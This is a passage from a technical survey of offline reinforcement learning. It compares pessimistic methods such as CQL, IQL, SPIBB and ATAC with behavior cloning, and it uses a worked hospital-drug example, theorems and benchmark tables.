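The fraction on the right is the probability of action a under the softmax policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q. The bracket is therefore the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrator's action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this loss cross-entropy and gives it as the standard one for behavior cloning with discrete actions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) calls it log-loss behavior cloning. As α grows, the squared term becomes negligible and CQL approaches behavior cloning, with Q as the classifier's scores.

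In the first ward, where 400 patients got drug A, 3 got drug B and 12 got drug C, drug A's Q would then exceed drug C's by ln(400/12), about 3.5, although recovery rates can't differ by more than 1. A softmax policy would reproduce the doctor's frequencies, and a policy that picks the highest Q would always give her most common drug. The identity is exact only for discrete actions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, for continuous actions, Kumar and colleagues approximate the log-sum-exp from random actions and actions of the current policy.

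Before the limit, the fallback is already visible. With a single decision per patient, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = average(a) − α ( π(a)/μ(a) − 1 ),

where π is the softmax policy and μ(a) is the share of patients to whom the doctor gave drug a. The penalty depends on shares where the LCB rule's depends on counts. In the second ward, where doctors used drug C more often, drug C has the highest Q for α between about 0.004 and 0.06, and drug A above that. In the first ward, drug A wins once α passes about 0.011. Multiplying every count in either ward by ten changes none of these thresholds, whereas it was enough to move the LCB rule from drug A to drug C in the first ward.

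Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a suitable α, the estimated value of the learned policy is a lower bound on its true value, and that the required α falls as the data grow. The objective doesn't lower α automatically, but the analyst can do so by hand. According to the tutorial, the method also tends to underestimate values too much.

Their bound also identifies the policy that escapes the penalty. In each state the penalty is proportional to

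Σ π(a)²/μ(a) − 1,

which is a chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities. As *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, it falls to zero when the learned policy matches the behavior policy exactly. Suppose a doctor gives two drugs equally often, to 10,000 patients each. A policy that always gives the better drug has a divergence of 1, and it would have the same divergence with ten patients on each. The same paper reports that CQL's performance falls as the share of random data in a mixed expert-and-random log rises. Part of that fall could simply reflect having fewer expert records.

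With moderate weights on pessimism, the algorithms fall between full reinforcement learning and imitation. *A Connection between One-Step Regularization and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) predicts that penalizing the critic with a weight of 1 gives policies most similar to those from one-step reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of the demonstrator's policy and improves that policy once.

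### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced, avoids estimating values for unseen actions at all. Its critic learns only from logged actions. Its policy comes from advantage-weighted regression, which maximizes the average over the log of

exp( β [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] ) · log π(a | s).

V(s) is an estimate of the state's value, the difference Q − V is the action's advantage, and β ≥ 0 sets how much the advantage counts. At β = 0 every record has a weight of 1, and the objective is log-loss cloning. For larger β, the solution with separate estimates for each drug is the doctor's share multiplied by exp(βQ) and rescaled to sum to 1. In the first ward this gives:

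| β | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| 20 | 22% | 68% | 10% |

Drug B overtakes the others based on three patients. IQL never recommends a drug the doctor didn't use, because an unused drug has a share of zero, but it doesn't penalize small samples among the drugs she did use. A low β protects against small samples by keeping the policy close to how often she prescribed each drug.

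### Penalties on uncertainty

Model-based methods, like Li and colleagues' algorithm, plan with a learned model of how patients respond. He (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describes two that train an ensemble of such models and change the reward where the predictions are uncertain. MOPO uses

penalized reward = reward − λU(s, a),

where U is the largest variance that any model in the ensemble predicts for the next state. MOReL draws a line instead. If two models disagree by more than a threshold about a state and action, the simulated patient goes to a state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and no exit.

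Raising MOReL's HALT penalty without limit makes the agent avoid unknown territory whenever it can. Inside known territory no penalty applies, and the agent maximizes reward. Suppose the models agree well enough for a drug to count as known once ten patients have received it. In the first ward, drugs A and C are then known and drug B is not, so the agent gives everyone drug C, which the doctor gave to twelve patients, or 3 percent. This is the opposite of cloning the doctor, and twelve patients may be too few to justify it. If the threshold is 100 patients, only drug A is known. If the threshold is so strict that no drug qualifies, every choice leads to HALT, so the method has no preference among the drugs and doesn't return to what the doctor did.

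As the penalty weight λ grows in MOPO, the agent chooses the path with the least total uncertainty, almost regardless of reward. Paths that are common in the data usually have low uncertainty, but predicted variance also includes real differences between patients. A drug with unpredictable effects could keep a high penalty even after a million records, so at the extreme MOPO may favor predictable treatments over common ones.

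Count-based penalties behave similarly over several steps. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get drug X on day one and then spread over 60 different states, with ten patients in each. The other 400 get drug Y, all reach the same state, and all get the same drug on day two. With a penalty of 1/√n at each step, the path through X costs 0.36 and the path through Y costs 0.10. Under a heavy enough penalty the planner chooses Y, while cloning would choose X for most patients. (This assumes no floor on the estimates. The algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues sets a floor of zero, which is why it returned the doctor's most common choices.)

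Using a learned model of the environment does not by itself prevent a method from copying the behavior policy. BREMEN starts its policy from a clone of the behavior policy and limits how far each update can move it, while COMBO applies a CQL-style penalty to simulated data. A method can also combine a penalty on uncertainty with a pull toward the behavior policy. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) adds a lower confidence bound to TD3+BC, computed from the disagreement between its two critics. During training, the method moves the actor's action a short distance in the direction that raises this bound. With a very large penalty on disagreement, that direction is toward actions on which the critics agree, whether or not the behavior policy took them often. The cloning term stays in the objective and pulls the policy toward the behavior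 policy's actions.

### Matching frequencies and staying within the support

At their limits, TD3+BC and CQL make the learner match how often the doctor chose each treatment, or her average dose, as does IQL at β = 0. MOReL's HALT penalty keeps the learner within the region where the data are good enough to predict outcomes. Support restriction is looser than both, since it allows any treatment the doctor would ever choose, however rarely.

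A learner that matches the doctor's treatment frequencies defers to her judgment about which treatment is best, because it is penalized for departing from her usual choice even when the outcomes clearly favor another. A learner that just has to stay within the support of her choices, meaning the treatments she has used, defers only to her judgment about which treatments are worth considering, and uses the recorded outcomes to choose among them. It can therefore choose a treatment she tried once by mistake, but not a good one she never learned about.

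The difference matters most when the best course combines pieces of several mediocre ones, such as one doctor's treatment on the first day and another's on the second. Researchers call this stitching. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says methods that constrain the policy toward the behavior policy have difficulty with it. A learner restricted only to the support can take each piece without penalty.

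### Milder pessimism

A strong penalty can also override what a network has learned about similar cases. If thousands of patients did well on 4 mg and 6 mg, then 5 mg is probably safe, but a penalty on every unrecorded dose lowers its estimated value anyway. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that existing methods are too pessimistic for this reason, and that the value function often drops sharply at the edge of the data. They propose a weaker requirement, that no unseen action be valued above the best action within the support. An unseen action's value may even be overestimated, as long as it doesn't exceed that cap.

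In its ideal form, the method gives every unseen action the value of the best supported action minus a small amount, so a policy that picks the highest-valued action never picks an unseen one. Lyu and colleagues prove that this policy does at least as well as the behavior policy, assuming finitely many states and exact knowledge of which actions the behavior policy uses. (In 2024 they corrected an error in one of the definitions, which they say only marginally affects the theory.) The cap doesn't correct the values of supported actions that have little data. In the first ward, an unused drug D would get a value just under drug B's, and the rule would choose drug B because of its three recoveries.

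Nobody knows the exact support in practice, so the algorithm trains a generative model of the doctor's choices, draws N actions from it, and gives an unseen action the highest estimated value among them. A smaller N makes the method more cautious. At N = 1, an unseen action gets, on average, the estimated value of the modeled doctor's own choice, so the most cautious setting compares new treatments with her typical result without copying her prescriptions. The quality of the generative model matters a great deal. Even if it differs from the doctor's policy by at most 1 percent, with N = 10, rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99, Lyu and colleagues' bound allows an overestimate of about 18 when the maximum possible value is 100.

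### Whether the amount of pessimism is the problem

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, dispute that milder pessimism is better. They argue that how well a policy carries over to situations absent from training depends on whether the penalty has the same symmetries as the problem. In their test task, a simulated arm has to reach the center of a circle. Its shoulder sits at one of four points a quarter-turn apart during training, and anywhere on the circle during testing. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which movement is best, so a good value function should give rotated scenes the same values.

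Two results have been proved for very wide neural networks that learn to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. First, if the values are the same for rotated versions of a scene, and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin, the policy is optimal in the new situations with high probability, however large the penalty. Second, there are cases in which a mild penalty that breaks the symmetry produces a suboptimal policy, while a far larger symmetric penalty produces an optimal one. The table gives average test scores over 50 runs in the arm task with ordinary networks, where a perfect score is about 1.

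| Largest penalty | Symmetric penalty | Asymmetric penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

In offline learning, the behavior policy determines how the penalty varies across states and actions. Suppose the doctor tries drug C only on weekdays, because the specialist who likes it works then. A pessimistic learner may prescribe drug C on weekdays and drug A on weekends, although the day has no effect on the infection. Lowering the penalty doesn't necessarily remove this pattern, which comes only from the staff schedule.

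Weltevrede and colleagues propose training the actor to give matching outputs for an original scene and its rotated copies. They tested this with IQL on data from a single shoulder position. The average score rose from 0.49 to 0.98 on expert data and from 0.32 to 0.85 on suboptimal data. Just adding rotated copies to the training data gave 0.94 and 0.61. The method requires knowing the symmetry in advance, which is easy for a rotating arm and much harder for patients. The researchers note that they tested it on only one task and two algorithms.

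Their result doesn't refute Lyu and colleagues, who study unseen actions within one environment, because the theorems concern new environments. The theorems also assume that an optimal action already has the highest pessimistic value in every training situation. Without that condition, an arbitrarily large penalty can do harm. In CQL's cloning limit, Q ranks treatments by how often the doctor gave them, so the assumption fails whenever her usual choice is wrong.

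## Guarantees of doing no worse than the behavior policy

A hospital that already treats most of its patients well may care less about finding the best policy than about not replacing the current one with something worse. Safe policy improvement is a guarantee of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

value of the learned policy ≥ value of the baseline − ζ,

where the baseline is usually the behavior policy and ζ is an allowed shortfall. Some methods get this guarantee by copying the baseline wherever data are thin. Others score every candidate policy by how much it is sure to gain over the baseline.

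### Copying the baseline where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced SPIBB, the most literal version of deference to the behavior policy. The analyst chooses a minimum count m. If the log contains an action fewer than m times in some state, the learned policy must take that action with the same probability as the behavior policy. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those logged at least m times in that state. The algorithm then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats the process until the policy stops changing.

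The table shows one such step, using numbers from Laroche and colleagues. The last column shows a relaxed variant, which may take a rarely seen action less often than the baseline does but never more often.

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | Enough data? | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
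| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The baseline gives the two well-sampled actions a total probability of 0.7, and SPIBB moves all of it to action 3. Action 4 looks best, but it has too little data for SPIBB to raise its probability. Action 1 looks worst, but it keeps its probability of 0.1 because it also has too little data. The policy's estimated value rises from 2.6 to 3.0, or to 3.2 with the relaxed variant. Always taking action 4 would have an estimated value of 4.

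In the first ward, 400 patients got drug A, 3 got drug B and 12 got drug C. With m = 10, only drug B is short of data, and SPIBB gives drug C to 99.3 percent of patients and drug B to the other 0.7 percent. With m = 20, drug C is short of data too, and the policy reproduces the ward's frequencies exactly. SPIBB copies only how often the doctor gave a drug. The doctor may have had a good reason to give drug B to those three patients, but the policy gives it to about one patient in 140 at random.

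For a kind of patient the log doesn't contain, every count is zero, so SPIBB follows the baseline, a fallback the LCB rule lacked. Laroche and colleagues describe their algorithm as "asking for help from the baseline" when its uncertainty is high. Among the offline methods, this is the closest to mentor deference. But the analyst must be able to evaluate the baseline in any state, which is much easier with an old dialogue system or a hand-written controller than with a doctor.

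### The safety theorem and its price

For S states and A actions, Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB is a safe improvement with

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/m) · ln( 2SA·2^S / δ ) ) − G.

V is the largest magnitude a policy's value can have. G is how much the learned policy beats the baseline in a model estimated from the log. G can't be negative, because the baseline satisfies the copying rule and the algorithm picks the best policy that satisfies it.

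The learned policy and the baseline treat rarely seen actions identically, so the proof can count everything between one well-sampled choice and the next as a single long action. The log contains direct samples of how these long actions turn out, but only if the baseline generated it. Each long action then has at least m samples, which limits the error in either policy's estimated value to half the first term above. The estimated difference between the two policies is therefore off by at most the whole first term.

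An earlier theorem by Marek Petrik and co-authors required at least m records of every state-action pair, which real logs almost never have. SPIBB removes that requirement, but a useful guarantee still needs a very large m. Even in the one-state ward, with recovery worth 1 and δ = 0.05, the first term falls to 0.1 only when m reaches about 17,500.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, calculated m for a simulated boat that earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall without going over. The task has 25 states and five actions. The baseline scores about 30 and the best policy 43. To guarantee a score no more than 8 points below the baseline, m has to be about 1.8 million. At that value, SPIBB would return the baseline unless the log had far more than ten million steps.

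Both groups of researchers used values of m between about 3 and 20 in their experiments. The safety they observed is evidence about those tasks, but the theorem does not explain it.

### How the fallback performs

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid where the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets of each size and measured the average score over all runs and over the worst 1 percent.

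Learning without caution improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies. This sometimes happened even with very large datasets, because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that they appear only once or twice in a large log. A robust method, which maximizes a policy's value in the worst environment compatible with the data, did even worse. Its agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were densest, and ignored the goal. Without a reference policy, absolute pessimism can select a policy whose outcome is predictable but bad.

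The researchers also tested a count-based penalty, which subtracts κ/√n from the reward. With κ = 0.003, it tied for the best average score. At 0.002 or below, it behaved like learning without caution, and at 0.004 or above, the agent stayed in the middle of the grid. Even at 0.003, its worst runs on small datasets fell below the baseline. The relaxed SPIBB variant had an equally good average and stayed above the baseline in its worst runs. Plain SPIBB did slightly worse than the relaxed variant.

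How much copying the baseline helps depends on how good the baseline is. In randomly generated environments with a baseline only a tenth of the way from random behavior to the best policy, learning without caution and learning with a count-based penalty both beat SPIBB on average, and both were very safe. SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets. With a baseline nine tenths of the way to the best policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe.

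Another test on the grid used data collected by a random policy, but the algorithms still copied the original baseline. The relaxed variant, which had previously beaten plain SPIBB, now did slightly worse. Laroche and colleagues explain that it had been benefiting from the behavior policy's tendency to choose better-than-average actions. Its earlier success therefore came partly from the behavior policy's competence, which affected the learner through which actions were common in the data.

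Scholl and colleagues later compared a wider range of methods. Methods that lower the estimated values of uncertain actions, as the LCB rule does, had better average scores, while methods that restrict how far the policy can move from the baseline did better in the worst 1 percent of runs, particularly when data were scarce.

### A softer rule and a claim that failed

SPIBB either freezes an action's probability or leaves it free. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the cutoff with a budget for change. In every state the learned policy π and the baseline π_b must satisfy

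Σ e(a) · |π(a) − π_b(a)| ≤ ε,

where e(a) is a bound on the error in the estimated value of action a and shrinks like 1/√n. In the first ward, with δ = 0.05, e is 0.15 for drug A, 0.89 for drug C and 1.79 for drug B. Moving 1 percent of patients from drug A to drug C uses about 0.010 of the budget, and moving them to drug B uses about 0.019.

With ε = 0.1, the best use of the budget is to move about 5 percent of patients to drug B, because its estimated gain is large enough to justify using more of the budget per patient. SPIBB with m = 10 would never have increased the use of drug B based on three recoveries. The soft rule does, but if drug B cured nobody, the ward's recovery rate would fall by only 3.6 percentage points.

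Nadjahi and colleagues offered two guarantees. The first limits the shortfall to εV/(1 − γ), but only for policies whose choices, according to the estimated model, are at least as good as the baseline's in every state. The second drops that condition and assumes instead that uncertainty doesn't grow much from one step to the next, so that on average e for the next decision is less than 1/γ times e for the current one.

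Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in general. Suppose 100 patients get the same drug and are spread evenly across 25 different states the next day. Each state then has four patients, so the uncertainty is at least five times as large, while the assumption allows a factor of less than 1.06 when γ is 0.95. Even two equally likely next states would violate it. In tests on random environments with a discount above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset for which the assumption held everywhere. By then, at least two later works had repeated the claim that the soft algorithms are provably safe.

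The corrected algorithm of Scholl and colleagues requires that, in each state, the average logged return after the learned policy's actions be at least as high as after the baseline's. Assuming that the recorded returns for each state-action pair are independent, they prove that the shortfall is at most εG/(1 − γ), where G is the largest absolute value of a total return. The corrected algorithm performs almost as well as the original. A soft version of the relaxed variant performs best in the SPIBB family but has no proven guarantee.

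They also ran the corrected algorithm on the boat with settings strict enough to make the guarantee meaningful. The baseline scored 29.5, and the guaranteed minimum was 21.5. The table gives the average score over the worst 1 percent of 10,000 runs for two ways of calculating the error bound.

| Steps in the log | Bound from counts | Bound that also uses variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
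| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

The guarantee held in every run, which suggests that it is much looser than necessary. With 5,000 steps on a task with 125 state-action pairs, the algorithm does little more than reproduce the baseline.

### When nobody has written the baseline down

SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities, and a doctor's are unknown. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the frequencies in the log, which amounts to behavior cloning, and then run SPIBB on the estimate. If R is the largest possible reward and N the number of patients followed from start to finish, the allowed shortfall grows by

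(2R / (1 − γ)) · √( (3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N ),

where δ′ is an additional chance of failure, counted twice. No setting of m removes this term. The researchers point out that without such a term one could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy produced it, and expect a safe improvement over that policy. In the one-state ward with 415 patients and δ′ = 0.025, it is 0.34, about half the ward's recovery rate.

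The estimated baseline also gives every action the same probability in states that the log doesn't contain, so SPIBB would pick a drug at random for patients in those states.

Performance was much better than the bound suggests. Simão and colleagues trained policies to steer a simulated helicopter, using 1,000 datasets of each size and a neural network as the clone. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the share of runs that beat the true baseline.

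| Policy | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Clone of the baseline | 1.47 (0.2%) | 1.88 (3%) |
| SPIBB with the true baseline | 2.85 (93%) | 3.34 (99%) |
| SPIBB with the clone | 2.29 (58%) | 2.97 (97%) |
| Soft version with the clone | 2.48 (76%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |
| Count-based penalty on the reward | 0.37 (0.6%) | 3.16 (88%) |
| No caution | −0.77 (0.1%) | 0.25 (8%) |

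Falling back on a clone of the baseline was enough to beat the baseline in most runs, even though the clone itself was clearly worse. With 3,000 steps, the count-based penalty did far worse than the clone, which it could have copied. The soft version did best among the methods without access to the true baseline, although its theoretical guarantee depends on the assumption that Scholl and colleagues refuted.

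### A game between actor and critic

Counting records doesn't work when states never repeat. In 2021 Tengyang Xie and co-authors proposed Bellman-consistent pessimism, a form of absolute pessimism that doesn't use counts. A value function f is Bellman-consistent for a policy if, on the logged states and actions, f(s, a) equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. Many functions satisfy this on the logged data but give different values elsewhere. The method scores each policy by the lowest value that any consistent function gives it and picks the policy with the highest score.

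ATAC, the algorithm in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turns this into relative pessimism. It uses two averages over the log:

L(π, f) = average of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

E(π, f) = average of [ f(s, a) − target(s, a) ]²

Here a is the doctor's action, f(s, π) is the value f gives to the learned policy's choice in the same state, and the target is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state under π. L measures how much better π is than the doctor according to f, and E measures how badly f fits the data. For each policy π, the critic picks the function f^π that minimizes L + βE, with β ≥ 0. This favors functions that rate π low relative to the doctor without contradicting the data too much. The actor then picks the policy that maximizes L(π, f^π).

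The learned policy is at least as good as the behavior policy μ for every β ≥ 0. J denotes a policy's value, and Q^π denotes the true value function of π.

1. By a standard identity, the performance difference lemma, (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(μ)) = L(π, Q^π).
2. The true value function fits the data perfectly, so E(π, Q^π) = 0 and adding βE(π, Q^π) changes nothing.
3. The critic chose f^π to minimize L + βE, so the total for Q^π is at least L(π, f^π) + βE(π, f^π). Since β and E are never negative, this is at least L(π, f^π).
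4. The actor's score for any policy is therefore never higher than its true gain over μ, multiplied by 1 − γ.
5. The behavior policy's own score is exactly 0, because f(s, μ) and f(s, a) have the same average whatever f is.
6. The actor picks the highest score, which is at least 0, so J(π) ≥ J(μ) for the policy it picks.

Step 3 holds for any non-negative β, so the size of β doesn't affect the argument. The proof also doesn't require an accurate critic. A bad critic makes the scores too low, but the behavior policy still scores 0.

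### What β does

At β = 0 the critic ignores rewards and can use any value function. In the one-state ward, with values between 0 and 1, it assigns 0 to every drug the policy uses more often than the doctor does and 1 to every drug the policy uses less often. The score is then minus half the sum of |π(a) − μ(a)|, which is 0 only when the policy copies the doctor exactly. With many states and a rich enough set of value functions, the actor has to match how often the doctor visits each state and takes each action there. When nothing is known about rewards, any departure from the doctor might be harmful. The paper concludes that imitation is the most pessimistic form of offline reinforcement learning.

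For β above 0, the one-state case can be solved by hand. If r(a) is a drug's recovery rate, the critic picks

f(a) = r(a) − ( π(a) − μ(a) ) / ( 2β μ(a) ),

kept between 0 and 1. Away from those limits, the actor's score is the gain in recovery rate minus ( Σ π(a)²/μ(a) − 1 ) / 2β. The penalty is the same chi-squared divergence that appears in the bound for CQL, so in this case the two methods penalize the same kind of departure from the doctor.

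Absolute pessimism uses the same critic but leaves out the comparison with the doctor. The table shows both versions for the first ward, assuming the recovery rates in the log are exact. It adds a drug D that the doctor never used. The four numbers are the percentages of patients who get drugs A, B, C and D.

| β | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96, 1, 3, 0 | no preference |
| 0.5 | 96, 1, 3, 0 | 34, 0, 1, 65 |
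| 10 | 91, 3, 7, 0 | 91, 3, 7, 0 |
| 100 | 38, 22, 40, 0 | 38, 22, 40, 0 |
| 1,000 | 0, 100, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 0, 0 |

The two versions agree when β is about 1.4 or higher. Below that, absolute pessimism gives some patients a drug nobody has tried, which seems odd for a cautious method. The critic lowers a drug's value the more the policy uses it, but no value can go below 0. Once drug A's value is low enough, the policy loses nothing by giving the remaining patients the untried drug. The relative version avoids this because it also takes into account the patients moved off drug A.

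The last row looks like a counterexample to the theorem, since both versions give everyone drug B after three recoveries. But the theorem as proved above assumes unlimited data. For a log of N records, the paper bounds the shortfall by a quantity of order

√(d/N) + βd/N,

leaving out the dependence on V and γ, where d measures how many policies and value functions the method considers. The actor's optimization error adds to this. The guarantee therefore holds for any β that is small compared with N, and β = 1,000 with 415 patients is not. To compete with the best policy that the data cover, β should grow like N^(2/3), which is slow enough to keep the floor. The pull toward the doctor then weakens as the log grows, as it does with the LCB penalty.

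### Varying β on simulated robots

The experiments testing this used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with ten random seeds per setting. The relative version beat the behavior policy at almost every β except very large ones. On one dataset it did so for β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only in a narrow range.

Even when β was tuned separately for each version, the absolute one sometimes scored below the behavior policy. The table gives median scores of the final policies. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data also include an expert policy's data.

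| Dataset | Behavior policy | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 86 | 95 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 65 | 112 | 47 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 95 | 40 |
| Robot hand with a pen, human data | 208 | 53 | 62 |
| Robot hand opening a door, human data | 29 | 3 | 7 |

The researchers chose β by testing policies in the simulator, which a purely offline learner can't do. They suggest starting at β = 0, deploying the policy, and raising β step by step until performance drops. On a ward, this would mean trying each setting on patients, which is no longer offline learning, though the floor makes it more acceptable.

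### Choosing the reference policy

ATAC compares every policy with the one that generated the data. ARMOR, which Mohak Bhardwaj, Tengyang Xie and co-authors introduced in 2023, allows any reference policy. It looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the reference across all models of the environment that fit the data. The reference has a gain of 0 over itself in every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case gain is at least 0. If the true environment is among the models, the chosen policy therefore can't be worse than the reference, even if the data don't cover the reference.

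Suppose a national guideline recommends drug D, which this ward has never used, and the analyst makes the guideline the reference. The log has no data on drug D, so its recovery rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Drug A's is at least 0.63, but if drug D cures everyone, switching to drug A would lose up to 0.37. Every alternative could be worse than drug D, so the method prescribes drug D to everyone. The LCB rule would choose drug A.

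The analyst is then deferring to the guideline's authors, even though the doctor produced all the data. The behavior policy usually serves as both the source of evidence and the standard to fall back on, but here those roles are separate. The guaranteed level of performance also depends on how good the reference policy is. If drug D is useless, the guarantee still holds, but the learned policy may be useless too.

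### When the floor gives way

Step 6 of the ATAC proof assumes that the actor could have picked the behavior policy. This assumption probably fails on the human demonstrations in the table above. Even with a well-tuned β, ATAC didn't improve on the behavior policy on any of the human datasets or the ones built partly from clones of human behavior. No other method in the comparison did either. The researchers suspect that the human demonstrators' actions depended on more than the current state, in which case no policy that depends only on the state can reproduce them.

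The same thing can happen on the ward if the doctor uses information that nobody records. Suppose half the patients look grey. Drug A cures 90 percent of grey patients and 50 percent of the others, and drug C does the reverse. A doctor who matches the drug to the patient's color cures 90 percent. The log shows a 90 percent recovery rate for both drugs, so any policy looks as good as hers. Yet every policy without access to the patient's color cures only 70 percent, including a perfect clone of her recorded frequencies. The guarantee protects against doing worse than the clone, which is 20 points below the doctor.

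Step 3 requires the true value function of every candidate policy to be among those the critic can choose. If it isn't, the critic may be unable to represent the scenario in which a policy does harm, and the score can exceed the true gain. Similarly, ARMOR requires the true model to be among those it can choose, and SPIBB requires a finite list of states that captures everything relevant. Nobody can check these conditions from the log alone.

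All these guarantees also concern the expected total of the recorded reward. ATAC guarantees only an average over future patients, so a policy that raises recovery by 10 points for one half and lowers it by 8 for the other can still satisfy it. The SPIBB bound, as Scholl and colleagues state it, applies from every recorded state, which protects groups that the record distinguishes. Neither guarantee protects against harms that the reward leaves out. If the hospital counts recoveries but not kidney damage, a policy can move everyone to a drug that damages kidneys and still be a certified improvement, even if the doctor avoided that drug for this reason.

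At β = 0, ATAC ignores the reward, so it would keep to the behavior policy even if the reward were false. Experiments with deliberately false rewards test how much of this protection remains at larger β. Cohen and Hutter's mentor theorem also uses a person's performance as the lower bound, but its agent can consult that person while it acts. Both guarantees are weak when the person performs poorly. If a doctor cures 40 percent of patients when 80 percent is possible, the guarantee is about 40 percent.

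## Experiments comparing offline reinforcement learning with behavior cloning

If pessimism were only deference to the behavior policy, a pessimistic learner would perform about as well as behavior cloning. When it does better on the same data, the recorded outcomes have probably changed some of its decisions. Early comparisons gave conflicting results on how often this happens. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried to explain the conflict with a theory of when each method should perform better and with experiments on mazes, robot arms and Atari games. Their offline method was CQL, introduced in an earlier paper that Kumar also led.

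### When each method should win

The theory assumes that an episode's total reward never exceeds 1, as when a robot either completes its task or fails. Write H for 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. Leaving out logarithms, Kumar and colleagues prove these upper bounds on the loss:

cloning: (C\* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

pessimistic learner: √(C\*SH/N) + C\*SH/N

The first term of the cloning bound doesn't depend on N, because a clone repeats the demonstrator's mistakes however much data it has. With 100 states, H = 100 and a million records, the bounds on pure expert data are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for the pessimistic learner. The two bounds are equal at a C\* of about 1.002, which allows the demonstrator about one wrong decision in 500. At a C\* of 1.01, the cloning bound rises to 0.51 and the pessimistic learner's stays at 0.11.

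No method can beat cloning on pure expert data in the worst case, but offline reinforcement learning can have an advantage on nearly expert data if few states are critical, meaning that only a few actions work there. A robot crossing a wide hall can head in many directions and still reach the exit, but only a few movements will get it through the doorway. Offline reinforcement learning can use rewards to settle on any action that works in the hall, while cloning has to learn the demonstrator's particular choices. Kumar and colleagues prove that one offline method does at least as well as cloning when critical states make up at most 1/H of the steps, where H is the episode length, or about one step per episode.

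The premises of this result are hard to reconcile. They put C\* within about 1/N of 1 and also require a minimum number of records for every action in every state. But with C\* that close to 1, the log should contain, on average, less than one record of an action that the best policy never takes.

Noise in the data can also help the offline learner. A perfect demonstrator makes no mistakes, so her log doesn't show how to recover from one, and a clone that drifts off course has nothing to copy. A noisy demonstrator's log shows mistakes and their consequences. If the noisy log covers the best policy's path well enough, Kumar and colleagues bound the pessimistic learner's loss at order √H, compared with H for a clone of an expert. No policy can lose more than 1 in this setting, so neither bound rules out any possible loss. The result is more useful as a prediction that offline learning will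 gain most on long tasks with noisy data.

### Expert data

Kumar and colleagues tested this on several kinds of task. In the mazes, a simulated four-legged robot walks to a target, and the data are 500,000 steps from a scripted controller. A simulated arm has to clear whatever blocks a drawer, open it and grasp an object, with 5,000 scripted episodes per task. The researchers discarded the failed episodes, so the arm's log contains only successes. For a simulated hand, the data are human demonstrations. The reward in every task is 1 for success. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. "Tuned" means the researchers adjusted CQL using only the log.

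| Task | Clone | CQL, default | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53 | 21 | 56 |
| Medium maze, data from varied starting points | 55 | 19 | 67 |
| Arm, unblocked drawer | 33 | 23 | 52 |
| Arm, drawer blocked by another drawer | 17 | 20 | 50 |
| Arm, drawer blocked by an object | 15 | 12 | 24 |
| Hand, hammer | 71 | 63 | 78 |
| Hand, door | 86 | 70 | 79 |
| Hand, pen | 73 | 64 | 74 |

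CQL beats the cloned policy on one of these eight tasks with default settings and on seven after tuning. The differences on the hand tasks are within the noise. No method succeeded more than about 5 percent of the time in a larger maze or on a fourth hand task.

The arm results are clearer, but neither method improved on the scripted demonstrator. The clone, trained on 5,000 successes and no failures, succeeded 15 to 33 percent of the time. Tuned CQL came closer to the script's performance but did not match it. On these tasks, rewards helped the learner recover more of the demonstrator's skill.

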